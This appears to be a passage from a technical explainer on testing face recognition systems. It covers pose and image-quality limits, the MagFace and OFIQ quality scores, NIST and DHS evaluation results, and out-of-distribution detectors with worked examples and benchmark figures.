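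Grother and colleagues made such plots for matchers from 16 developers, using 141,331 news photographs of 3,548 adults. They set each matcher's threshold so that one in 1,000 different-person pairs matched when both faces were near frontal, then kept it fixed for all other angles. False non-matches were generally rarest when both faces were frontal and next rarest when both heads had turned by the same amount. The rate rose as the difference between the angles grew. Limiting the angle in each picture separately does not account for this difference, since two faces turned 40 degrees the same way may be easier to compare than one frontal face and one turned by 40 degrees. If every reference image is frontal, a limit on the probe's angle is enough, but otherwise the developer should also test and limit the difference between the two angles.

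The effect of yaw on false matches varied more between matchers. For many of the more accurate ones, the false match rate hardly changed. Others produced very few false matches between faces at different angles, apparently because they could not match such faces at all. A third group produced more false matches, which Grother and colleagues describe as a security weakness in uses such as unlocking a phone. With these matchers, turning the head makes it easier to pass as someone else, and a developer who plotted only false non-matches would miss this.

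NIST also searched for turned faces in databases of up to 691,282 frontal portraits. Many algorithms were highly accurate with frontal pictures taken on the same day but much less accurate when the head was tilted 40 degrees up or down. Most failed on profiles, though a few did not. When NIST required a high similarity score, as a surveillance system would, accuracy began to fall at smaller angles, because yaw lowers the scores even when the right person still ranks first. An angle limit found for a system that shows an examiner a ranked list may therefore be too generous for one that raises alarms automatically.

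These results date from 2017, and developers have since replaced their matchers, so the plots are now useful for their method but not as a guide to any current product. Even in 2017, most entrants failed on profile views, but some succeeded on the same pictures. The pose limit applies to one version of one matcher at one threshold, and an update can move it in either direction. The limit also depends on the test pictures. Professional photographers took most of the news photographs, which showed only adults and had no focus or exposure problems. A curve from that set gives no evidence about blurred pictures of turned heads, or about children.

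NIST took its yaw values for the news photographs from an automatic estimator and describes them as noisy. The noise puts some strongly turned heads in the near-frontal group and some near-frontal heads in the strongly turned groups, which blurs the point where errors begin to rise. If the tester sorts the pairs with the same pose software that will run in service, each group already contains the mix of true angles that the software will let through. The developer can then set the limit on the measured angle without a separate margin for measurement error. This works only while the live pictures resemble the test pictures. If far more people turn their heads in service, more of the pictures measured at 12 degrees will really be at 25.

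The tester should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. When a matcher could not make a template from a picture, Grother and colleagues gave the comparison the lowest possible score, which counts as a non-match. This reflects what happens to a traveller at a gate, which stays shut in either case. But it hides the difference between a matcher that refuses profile views and one that wrongly returns "no match" for them. It also lowers the false match rate of the matcher that refuses, because each refused pair of different people counts as a correct non-match.

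### Conditions other than pose

The distance between the eyes, in pixels, is a common measure of how much detail a face image contains. The algorithms in the 2025 results measured this distance with average errors of 2.8 to 10.8 pixels on 40 mostly frontal pictures up to 1,000 pixels wide. Yaw also affects the measurement, because the visible distance shrinks as the head turns, to half its true value at 60 degrees. NIST expects algorithms to report the distance as if the head had not turned, for instance by dividing the visible distance by the cosine of the yaw. Without this correction, a program may prompt someone to step closer when they only need to face the camera.

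Blur is harder to measure because it has several causes. Yang and colleagues tested whether each algorithm's sharpness value fell as blur increased, first on mugshots blurred in steps by computer and then on outdoor video frames blurred by hot air rising from the ground. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that an algorithm ordered the pictures perfectly by blur. An Idemia algorithm scored −0.80 on the computer-made blur but +0.33 on the outdoor frames, so it tended to rate the more turbulent pictures as sharper. A Neurotechnology algorithm scored −0.74 and −0.90, respectively. Uneven outdoor lighting may explain some of the difference, but developers should still test a blur check on the kind of blur they expect. NIST measures blur relative to face size, dividing the blur's width by the distance between the eyes, because a five-pixel blur ruins a small face but barely affects a large one.

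NIST's newer measure of face covering is the share of the area between the eyebrows, the chin and the sides of the face that is hidden. It leaves out the forehead, so a low hat may not count. The average error on 30 pictures ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points. For an earlier version of the measure, Yang and colleagues suspected that large errors came from differing definitions of covering, such as an algorithm counting a beard or glasses frames. A written condition should specify whether such things count.

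A second face may have caused one of the errors that Estrada-Real and colleagues found in vision-language models, but algorithms differ widely in how accurately they count faces. In NIST's test on 92 pictures from a border-crossing setting, one algorithm missed 2 percent of the faces and another missed 83 percent. A third missed few but reported an average of 0.42 false faces per picture, so a rule of one face per picture would cause many false refusals. NIST counted a face only if the distance between its eyes was more than 2 percent of the picture's width. Any written condition needs a similar minimum, or a face on a distant poster could stop a comparison.

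A single picture is not enough to establish the age gap, which is the time between the two photographs. Software can estimate how old the person in each photograph looks, but the difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. The dates have to come from records, though a passport's issue date can be later than the date of its photograph. Busch reports that studies have consistently found lower performance for children, so a matcher tested on adults also needs the person's date of birth or a rule about who may use it.

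A picture can pass every check separately and still fall outside the tested conditions. A face with a yaw of 14 degrees, slight blur and the smallest permitted eye distance is within each range, but the tester may never have tried the three together. The test set should include such combinations, or the developer should narrow the ranges until the test set covers the combinations they allow.

The table below applies this to an imaginary matcher that compares a live picture with a frontal reference. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would replace them with test results. The margins assume that the tester knew the true values, so the developer would still need to allow for measurement error.

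| Condition | Tested range | How measured | Readable from the image? | Margin | Action when exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | Up to 15° either way | Pose software | Yes | 5°: refuse above 10° | Ask the person to face the camera |
| Pitch | Up to 15° up or down, with zero defined | Pose software | Yes | 7°: refuse above 8° | Adjust the camera's height or the head |
| Roll | Up to 30° either way | Line between the eyes | Yes | 2°: refuse above 28° | Straighten the head or the camera |
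| Distance between the eyes | At least 60 pixels | Eye positions, corrected for yaw | Yes | 5 pixels: refuse below 65 | Ask the person to step closer |
| Blur | Width up to 2% of eye distance | Blur software tested on real blur | Yes, with large errors | 0.5 points: refuse above 1.5% | Take another picture |
| Covering of the face | Up to 10% between eyebrows and chin | Software that marks hidden areas | Yes, with large errors | 6 points: refuse above 4% | Ask the person to uncover the face, or use another method |
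| Number of faces | Exactly one above a minimum size | Face detector | Yes | Count faces slightly below the minimum size | Take another picture with one person in view |
| Age gap | Up to 10 years | Dates of both photographs | **No** | 1 year if only the issue date is known | Find a newer reference image |
| Person's age | 18 or over | Date of birth in the record | **No** | None if the record is reliable | Send the case to an examiner |
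| Camera and location | The kiosk model and lighting used in the test | Installation records | **No** | None | Test the new setting before using it |
| Matcher version and threshold | The tested version and threshold | Software settings | **No** | None | Repeat the tests |

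## Whether an image quality score should decide

Seven of the eleven conditions in that table can come from the picture itself, and each needs its own limit and its own tests. Many systems instead use a single overall quality score, which predicts how useful a picture will be for recognition, and refuse any picture that scores below a cut-off.

The idea of a quality score comes from fingerprint recognition. *Approaches to Facial Image Quality* (Halfen, Rajaraman and Wayman, 2021) quotes a definition of fingerprint quality as "a predictor of matcher performance before a matcher algorithm is applied". Fingerprint agencies rely heavily on such scores. *Why measure quality* (Grother, 2021) mentions that some agencies pay the attending operators according to the quality of the prints.

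By this definition, a quality score is an early confidence check, not a scope check. It is also computed from only one picture, while a comparison involves two.

### How a network learns to score a face

Researchers first looked for simple properties that predict success. Phillips, Beveridge and Givens, in *FRVT 2006 quo vidas face quality*, found that a picture's edge density could change the estimated chance of successful verification from about 0.15 to 0.85. But the effect differed between algorithms, and between indoor and outdoor pictures, so no single limit on edge density would have suited every system.

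Later developers trained neural networks to produce the score, such as FaceQnet, whose first full version appeared in *Biometric Quality* (2020). These networks need training pictures labelled for quality, using either human judgement or similarity scores. Human judgement is doubtful because people may not know which properties of a face help a matcher.

*MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) measures image quality without needing quality labels. The cosine formula divides by the length of a picture's vector, so the length does not affect the similarity score. MagFace trains the network so that this length measures the picture's quality.

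During training, the network keeps one central vector for each person. Let *θ* be the angle between a picture's vector and the centre for the person it shows. An older method, ArcFace, adds a fixed margin to *θ* before it calculates the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, a picture 20 degrees from its centre counts as if it were 49 degrees away. This forces the network to pull pictures of the same person closer together. MagFace lets the margin depend on the vector's length *a* and adds a second term that favours long vectors:

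*L* = −log [ *e*^(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*(*a*))) / ( *e*^(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*(*a*))) + Σ *e*^(*s* cos *θ*ⱼ) ) ] + *λ* *g*(*a*)

The angles *θ*ⱼ are measured to the other people's centres, and *s* and *λ* are constants. As a vector gets longer, the margin *m*(*a*) grows, which raises the first term of the loss, and the penalty *g*(*a*) shrinks, which lowers the second. If a picture already lies close to the right centre, the wider margin adds almost nothing to the loss, so training makes its vector longer. If the picture is blurred and lies far from its centre, a wide margin raises the loss steeply, so training makes its vector short.

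Meng and colleagues prove that, when *λ* is large enough, each picture's loss is lowest at exactly one vector length. That length increases as the picture moves closer to its own centre and further from the others. The proof applies to training pictures, which have a centre in the network. A traveller at a gate usually has none, so the length of a new picture's vector is only a prediction, and tests have to show how useful it is.

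The tests were encouraging. Meng and colleagues trained their model on 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, then grouped 100,000 other pictures by vector length and averaged the faces in each group. The average faces were sharper in groups with longer vectors. Pictures with lengths around 15 were very noisy or showed no face, and as lengths rose from 20 to 40, the faces changed from profile, blurred or partly hidden to frontal and distinct. In a set that mixes frontal and profile pictures, the distribution of lengths peaked at about 28 and 34. Meng and colleagues attribute the lower peak to the frontal faces, but this contradicts their other results and is probably a mistake.

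Meng and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring pictures from three test sets and measured how many same-person pairs still failed to match. Discarding by vector length left fewer failures than using six rival scores. General measures of image quality mostly did worse because they don't account for pose, expression or a covered face. Vector length kept its advantage when an ArcFace network did the matching, so it can predict another matcher's errors to some extent, though MagFace and ArcFace are closely related. *A Deep Insight into Measuring Face Image Utility* (2021) notes that a picture's usefulness depends on both the picture and the recognition system. A commercial matcher that handles blur well may succeed on pictures that a MagFace network scores poorly.

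### One number or several

MagFace supplies the overall score in OFIQ, an open-source program for checking face images. The German Federal Office for Information Security developed OFIQ as the reference software for ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for measuring face image quality, and eu-LISA now maintains it. *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a page on Busch's website, describes the score as a whole number from 0 to 100 that predicts recognition performance. Four sample pictures in Busch's slides score 84, 61, 26 and 7.

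The standard also defines component scores for separate properties such as pose, exposure and open eyes. In OFIQ, the MagFace network calculates the overall score directly from the face rather than averaging these components. A sharp profile and a blurred frontal face could therefore receive the same overall score for different reasons. If a matcher handles blur but fails on profiles, no cut-off on that score would accept the blurred face and refuse the profile.

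Components are also more useful to the person in front of the camera. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives the example of a rejected passport photo. With only an overall score of 26, the software could just tell the person to try again. If it also measures a yaw of 20 degrees, a mouth opening of 0.08 (the gap between the lips divided by the distance from the eyes to the chin) and a background uniformity of 0.8, and detects glasses, it can tell the person to face forward, close their mouth, change the background and take off the glasses.

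Some defects are outside the person's control. *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out that heavy file compression can damage a picture that the user uploads or another agency supplies. The remedy then is to ask for the original file. OFIQ's list of components also lacks checks for motion blur and gaze direction. Its developers plan to add them in version 2.0, which they hope to release in 2027. Until then, a picture of someone who moved may score badly overall without triggering the one useful instruction, to hold still.

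NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* lists uses for both kinds of score. A low overall score can be a reason to take a new picture or switch to another method, such as fingerprints. Averages over large collections can show that one site takes worse pictures than another, or that quality falls at certain hours or seasons. These averages can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong, whereas each mistaken refusal affects a particular person.

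### What discarding the worst pictures achieves

Researchers judge an overall quality score with an error-versus-discard curve. They take many comparisons between pictures of the same person, fix the similarity threshold, and measure the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons that fail to match. Then they discard the comparisons whose pictures have the lowest quality scores and recalculate the rate on the rest. The curve plots this rate against the share discarded, and it falls steeply if the score is good.

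Suppose 100 of 10,000 same-person comparisons fail. Discarding the worst 5 percent removes 500 comparisons, of which 40 would have failed and 460 would have succeeded. The remaining 9,500 contain 60 failures, so the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.63 percent. The table compares this with a score that picks at random and with one that ranks every failure below every success:

| Rule | Discarded | Failures left | False non-match rate | Successes lost |
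|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard nothing | 0 | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| Random score, worst 5% | 500 | 95 | 1% | 495 |
| Score in the example, worst 5% | 500 | 60 | 0.63% | 460 |
| Perfect score, worst 1% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect score, worst 5% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 400 |

The curve does not always fall as more low-scoring comparisons are discarded. In a small example from Yang, eight comparisons have quality scores of 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27, and those scoring 74, 32 and 27 fail. The failure rate starts at 38 percent. Discarding the comparison that scored 27 lowers the rate to 29 percent, but also discarding the one that scored 29, which was a success, raises it to 33 percent. Discarding the one that scored 32 then lowers it to 20 percent. The remaining failure has the third-highest score, so removing it would mean discarding six of the eight comparisons.

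The curve also doesn't show what happens to the people whose pictures are discarded. In the larger example, 560 people fail at the first attempt, 500 because of the quality score and 60 because of the matcher. Without the score, only 100 would have failed. If the 500 have new pictures taken and 1 percent of those fail, the total number of failures drops from 100 to 65, which takes about 14 new pictures for each failure prevented. If the new pictures are no better than the old ones, the same 40 people fail again and the total stays at 100.

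A gate can instead let the matcher try every picture and ask for a new one only when the comparison fails. This takes 100 new pictures instead of 500, and it reaches all 100 failures, including the 60 that the quality score missed. It also gives an impostor extra attempts, so the operator should limit the number of tries. The quality score is more useful when a failure would go unnoticed, as when a camera searches passers-by against a watchlist and nobody learns that it missed someone.

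### What NIST found

NIST compares webcam pictures from US airport arrivals with good photographs that the same people supplied for visa-like applications. It uses 15 accurate matchers from different developers, sets the threshold so that 1 percent of same-person comparisons fail, and discards the 1 or 5 percent of webcam pictures with the lowest quality scores. If the scores identified failures perfectly, discarding 1 percent of the pictures would bring the failure rate to zero. NIST reports that the quality algorithms do not always give low scores to the pictures that fail.

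NIST repeats the test with starting failure rates of 0.5, 2 and 5 percent. The algorithms do best at 0.5 percent, where the failures are the least recognisable pictures. The relative improvement is smaller at 5 percent. This makes sense because a picture with hardly any visible face is easy to spot, while a slightly poor one may fail with one matcher and pass with another.

A second test uses pictures from kiosks, with varied poses, uneven lighting and cluttered backgrounds. More of these are very poor, so NIST discards 20 percent. Some failures still come from pictures with better scores. Yang reports that algorithms generally do worse on kiosk pictures than on webcam ones, although kiosks are where an operator might most want a quality check.

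By August 2025, Yang and colleagues had plotted curves for 35 algorithms. Of three versions from Secunet, the company that builds OFIQ, the one that supplies OFIQ's overall score reduced failures the most in Yang's comparison. Busch goes further and calls OFIQ the best performer in the NIST test, and Secunet's Johannes Merkle has said that it came first out of 53. Both men have a stake in OFIQ, since Merkle works for its developer and Busch leads meetings of its users. Even if OFIQ did come first, and so ranks pictures better than its rivals do, refusing the low-ranked ones may not be worthwhile.

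### The American and European evaluations

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs airport and border checks, tested that second question. In a study published in January 2026, Yevgeniy Sirotin, Jerry Tipton, John Howard and Arun Vemury ran OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, they found that the overall score had "extremely limited utility" in the department's uses. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had rated as very low quality, and filtering by score "did not substantially reduce error rates". In some cases, taking another picture added time without significantly improving quality.

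This is compatible with NIST's curves. In the example of 10,000 comparisons, pictures in the worst 5 percent fail 8 percent of the time, against 0.63 percent for the others. Low-scoring pictures are therefore about 13 times as likely to fail, yet 92 percent of them still match. This makes the score more useful to a researcher who wants to rank pictures than to an officer who has to turn people away because of it.

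Better matchers make the officer's problem worse. Grother reported in 2021 that the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.17 percent of searches of a database of 1.6 million. At that rate, 10,000 searches contain 17 failures. Discarding 5 percent of the pictures would remove 500 searches, and at least 483 of them would have succeeded, even if the quality score identified every failure. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) uses tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency to make the same general point, that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

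Earlier DHS results seem to suggest the opposite, but bad pictures can cause most errors even if most of them are still matched correctly. *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool* (Biometric Update) reports that systems in the department's 2022 technology trials matched 95 percent of people correctly, and that an official attributed 75 percent of the errors to image capture problems. Sirotin himself told Nextgov in *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) that errors generally came from the cameras, not the algorithms. Some capture problems may also leave no usable picture to score, and fixing those requires a better camera.

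The European evidence is more favourable to OFIQ, but it only compares OFIQ with another quality score. eu-LISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well quality scores predicted the accuracy of eu-LISA's own matching system. OFIQ did significantly better than the score from the contractor that had supplied the matcher, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*. This is notable because the contractor knew its own matcher and should have had the advantage. It also gives agencies a reason to avoid depending on a vendor's private score, as the Joint Research Centre had recommended in 2019. But the comparison cannot establish that either score is good enough to justify a refusal, which is what the DHS researchers doubted.

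Busch replied to DHS that the size of its study's dataset and the choice of systems, from 15 vendors, made the study less applicable to the aims of OFIQ's users, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. The objection to the choice of systems has some force for eu-LISA, which needs to know about one matcher rather than sixteen, but less for a buyer who has not yet chosen a product. When Busch replied, eu-LISA had not yet connected OFIQ to the systems it runs, so neither side could cite results from daily use there.

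### Enrolment and matching

A better argument for OFIQ is that enrolling people differs from matching them. Biometric Update notes that OFIQ is meant for processes beyond those DHS handles, and NIST stresses quality control for any picture an agency will keep as a reference for later comparisons. A poor reference image affects every comparison until someone replaces it, whereas a poor probe image affects only one. At enrolment there may also be no earlier photograph to test the new one against, so the operator can't rely on a failed match to reveal a poor image.

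Suppose the 500 low-scoring pictures in the example are passport photographs, each used in 50 border crossings. At a failure rate of 8 percent, each picture would cause an average of 4 failures. A new picture with a failure rate of 1 percent would cause an average of half a failure. Replacing all 500 would then prevent 1,750 failures, compared with 35 if each picture were used only once. Retaking a picture is also less disruptive at a passport office than at a border gate with a queue.

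This calculation assumes that low-scoring reference images fail as often as low-scoring probes. NIST's main test cannot confirm this because it scores only the webcam probes. The calculation also assumes that the second photograph is better. The defence is also limited because ISO/IEC 29794-5 covers probe images too. The DHS findings apply directly to probe images, where a low overall score looks like a weak reason to refuse.

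The DHS researchers did think OFIQ might be useful for choosing the best of several pictures. A kiosk camera can take ten frames in a second and send the highest-scoring one to the matcher. A ranking mistake does little harm, because the person still gets an answer. If even the best frame fails a component check that the developer has tied to the conditions the matcher was tested under, the program can refuse it and name the defect. Scores can also be lower for some groups of people than for others, which is another reason not to turn anyone away on the overall score alone.

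### Why the curves say little about false matches

Every comparison in these curves is between two pictures of the same person, so the only possible error is a false non-match. The curves therefore can't show whether discarding poor pictures prevents false matches.

A system that makes a million comparisons between different people, at a threshold that produces 100 false matches, has a false match rate of one in 10,000. The effect of discarding the 50,000 comparisons with the lowest-quality pictures depends on how those pictures score. If poor pictures cause false matches as often as good ones do, 95 false matches remain and the rate is unchanged. If poor pictures produce only low similarity scores, all 100 remain and the rate rises slightly because fewer comparisons are left. If very poor pictures tend to resemble one another and cause half of the false matches, 50 remain and the rate falls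 by almost half. The last case is possible because some very poor pictures produce falsely high scores.

The theory behind MagFace gives some hope here, because a vector grows longer as it moves away from other people's centres. But when Meng and colleagues tested vector length as a quality score, they measured only false non-matches. No score for a single picture can show that two people closely resemble each other. Sharp, frontal photographs of identical twins deserve high quality scores, but a matcher may still confuse the twins.

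For a phone lock or a police search, where a false match can let in a thief or bring suspicion on a stranger, the developer should draw a second curve from different-person pairs, using the same quality cut-offs and similarity threshold. This curve takes far more data than the first. At a rate of one false match in 10,000, a test with 100,000 independent pairs would contain only about ten false matches, too few to show whether the discarded pictures had caused a disproportionate number of them.

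## Detecting unfamiliar inputs that no stated condition covers

A cartoon of a face, a photograph of someone in a silicone mask, and a picture from a camera that has started to swap two colours can all be frontal, sharp and evenly lit. Such pictures may pass every check on a list of conditions because the person who wrote the list never thought of them. To catch them, developers use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much an input differs from the training data. The system refuses the input when the score passes a cut-off. Unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for error when labelled examples exist, but nobody has collected any for these inputs.

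### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of neural network classifier can become more confident as its inputs get stranger. The network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. It computes a raw number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities.

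A ReLU network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input *x* by a growing number *α*, the result eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a steady rate, and one class almost always has the highest rate. Its probability is

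*p* = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−*α* *d*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ))

The sum runs over the other classes, *d*ⱼ is the winning class's rate minus class *j*'s rate, and *b*ⱼ is a constant. Every *d*ⱼ is positive, so as *α* grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and *p* approaches 1. A rule that refuses low-confidence inputs will therefore never catch these inputs. With two classes, *d* = 1 and *b* = 0, the probability is 73 percent at *α* = 1, 99.3 percent at *α* = 5 and 99.995 percent at *α* = 10.

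The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum and a picture cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95 percent on ordinary test pictures, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 83 percent on smoothed random noise. The researchers then multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the network was 99.9 percent confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and moved the pixels back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of the resulting images.

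Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues retrained the network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise, including the nearby pictures that raised its confidence most. Average confidence fell to 10 percent on noise and 26 percent on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. But training on noise, which is easy to generate, did not lower confidence on pictures of unfamiliar objects that resemble the familiar ones. Average confidence stayed at 76 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 other classes.

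### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. If *f*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, this is

max over *k* of e^(*f*ₖ) / Σ e^(*f*ⱼ)

It depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 give a highest probability of 99.5 percent, and so do logits of 3, −3 and −3. The energy score keeps the information that this conversion discards:

*E* = *T* log Σ e^(*f*ⱼ/*T*)

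*T* is a constant, often 1. With *T* = 1, the two sets of logits score about 10 and 3, and the detector treats the input with the lower score as less familiar. This helps if unfamiliar inputs produce low logits for every class. The theorem still applies, because the winning logit can keep rising as the input moves away from the training data, and the energy score rises with it.

Other detectors work on the features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points around an average, *μ*_c, and measures how far the new input's features *h* lie from the nearest average:

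*D* = min over *c* of √[ (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c) ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. A step in a direction where familiar pictures vary a lot counts for less than the same step in a direction where they hardly vary.

The nearest-neighbour detector instead stores the features of many training pictures and measures the distance from *h* to the closest one, or to the *k*-th closest. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) compare this with the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only a few averages and one matrix but assumes that the clouds are bell-shaped and spread in similar ways. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume this, but the developer has to store and maintain the reference set. As a compromise, they propose recording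 the lowest and highest value of each measurement within groups of training pictures, then counting how many of a new picture's values fall outside those ranges.

The scores can disagree, as in a hypothetical network that separates cats from dogs using two features. Cats have a mean of (0, 0) and dogs have a mean of (12, 0). Both classes have a standard deviation of 3 in the first feature and 1 in the second, and the features are uncorrelated within each class. An ambiguous photograph of a small dog has feature values (6, 0), and a picture of an aeroplane has feature values (0, 6).

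For the dog, the squared Mahalanobis distance to either centre is 6²/3² + 0²/1² = 4, so *D* = 2. For the aeroplane, the squared distance to the cat centre is 0²/3² + 6²/1² = 36, so *D* = 6. The dog centre is further away, at √(12²/3² + 6²/1²), or about 7.2. If the closest stored training pictures are at (5, 1) and (0, 1), the scores are:

| Score | Ambiguous dog at (6, 0) | Aeroplane at (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
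| Highest class probability | 50% | 99.97% |
| Ordinary distance to the cat centre | 6 | 6 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre | 2 | 6 |
| Distance to the nearest stored picture | 1.4 | 5 |

The probabilities assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that cats and dogs are equally common. If the system used class probability alone, it would refuse the dog and call the aeroplane a cat. Both distance-based detectors correctly rank the aeroplane as less familiar than the dog. By the Mahalanobis measure, about 14 percent of real cats lie at least 2 units from their centre, but only about one in 66 million lies at least 6 units away.

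Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder with face matchers. A matcher's network may have learned by sorting pictures of the people in its training set, but nearly every traveller at a gate is someone else. A low probability for every training identity is therefore normal and no reason to refuse a picture. Distances between templates have a similar weakness, because templates are supposed to differ from person to person. A developer would probably do better with features from an earlier layer or a separate network, and should test the detector on ordinary pictures of new people before relying on it to detect cartoons.

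### How well the detectors do

Researchers compare detectors by training a classifier on one set of pictures, then mixing in pictures from other sets. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides these unfamiliar sets into "near" and "far". *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near sets as closer to the familiar classes in meaning or appearance. But *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the split is based on how hard detection proved to be. "Near" results on ImageNet therefore partly reflect performance on sets where earlier detectors did poorly.

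The usual measure is the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. Lower is better, and a detector that guessed at random would accept 95 percent. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that, on the OpenOOD benchmark, a method that compares images with text accepted 18 percent of pictures of textures, a far set, but 61 percent of those in NINCO, a hand-checked near set.

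In the broadest recent comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers and 15 sets of unfamiliar images. They built one of the sets from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and set aside 2,597 that fitted none of the 1,000 classes or left the annotators unsure. Two people examined each of these using a reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined when they disagreed. The reviewers found 655 pictures of something identifiable outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

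With the most accurate of the eight classifiers and the best detector for each set, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted was 1 percent for plants, 17 percent for NINCO and 65 percent for the new set. This flatters the detectors, since Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 after seeing the results, and an operator waiting for an unknown camera fault can't do that. The new set is also deliberately hard because every picture in it had already passed as one of the familiar classes. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that individual detectors accepted with three of the classifiers:

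| Detector | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85.8 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Energy score | 88.9 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling features to equal length | 82.3 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |

ResNet50 is an old and fairly small network, EVA02-L is the most accurate on familiar pictures, and DINOv3-7B is the largest. The plain Mahalanobis distance beat class probability on EVA02-L but was hardly better than guessing on DINOv3-7B. A detector's success with one network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with another.

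Some older benchmark results understated how well detectors work, because many test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images include pictures of familiar classes. A detector that correctly accepts those pictures is marked wrong. On cleaned samples of 11 older sets, the average share of images accepted by the best detector fell from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. For a set of species photographs, it fell from 40 to 15 percent.

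Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words. Such a model can compare a picture with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and with a list of names of other things. The detector divides the picture's total similarity to the familiar names by its total similarity to all the names, and a low result indicates that the picture is unfamiliar. With no extra list, the eight models accepted 78 percent of the new set on average. The acceptance rate fell to 59 percent when a language model supplied 20 close relatives of each familiar class, such as similar breeds, and to 14 percent when the list contained the true names of the unfamiliar objects.

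The models could therefore separate most of these pictures from the familiar ones when given a list of what to look for. But the results depended heavily on the list. The list of close relatives let through 40 percent of the plant photographs, while a list of 5,000 dictionary words far from the familiar classes let through 1 percent. On the new set, the dictionary words did worse, letting through 75 percent.

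### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas will not fix this. Class probabilities and energy scores measure how uncertain the choice among familiar labels is, and feature distances measure how unusual the model's internal description of the input is. Neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, and when a classifier is trained only on familiar classes, nothing in its training requires it to learn to distinguish such inputs from familiar ones.

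In the cats and dogs example, both classes have the same average for the second feature, so it does not help to tell them apart. If training had discarded that feature, the aeroplane would sit exactly at the centre of the cats, and no distance measure could show that it was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues produced a real case by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had a 53.7 percent chance of ranking a random dog as less familiar than a random familiar picture, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random.

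Detectors based on class probabilities fail differently. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so the classifier rightly spreads probability across several labels. Li and colleagues found that such detectors ranked these familiar pictures above unfamiliar ones only about 60 percent of the time. Pictures of striped textures, which no ImageNet class describes, produced about as much certainty as familiar pictures.

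Li and colleagues tested how much of the failure comes from the features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's ranking score stayed more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult set. They call this gap irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

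A second experiment better explained the poor results. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most useful directions among the features, and the Mahalanobis detector's ranking score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar set made the detector worse on others. The word lists in the other study led to the same difficulty. The network contains much of the needed information, but which part matters depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive.

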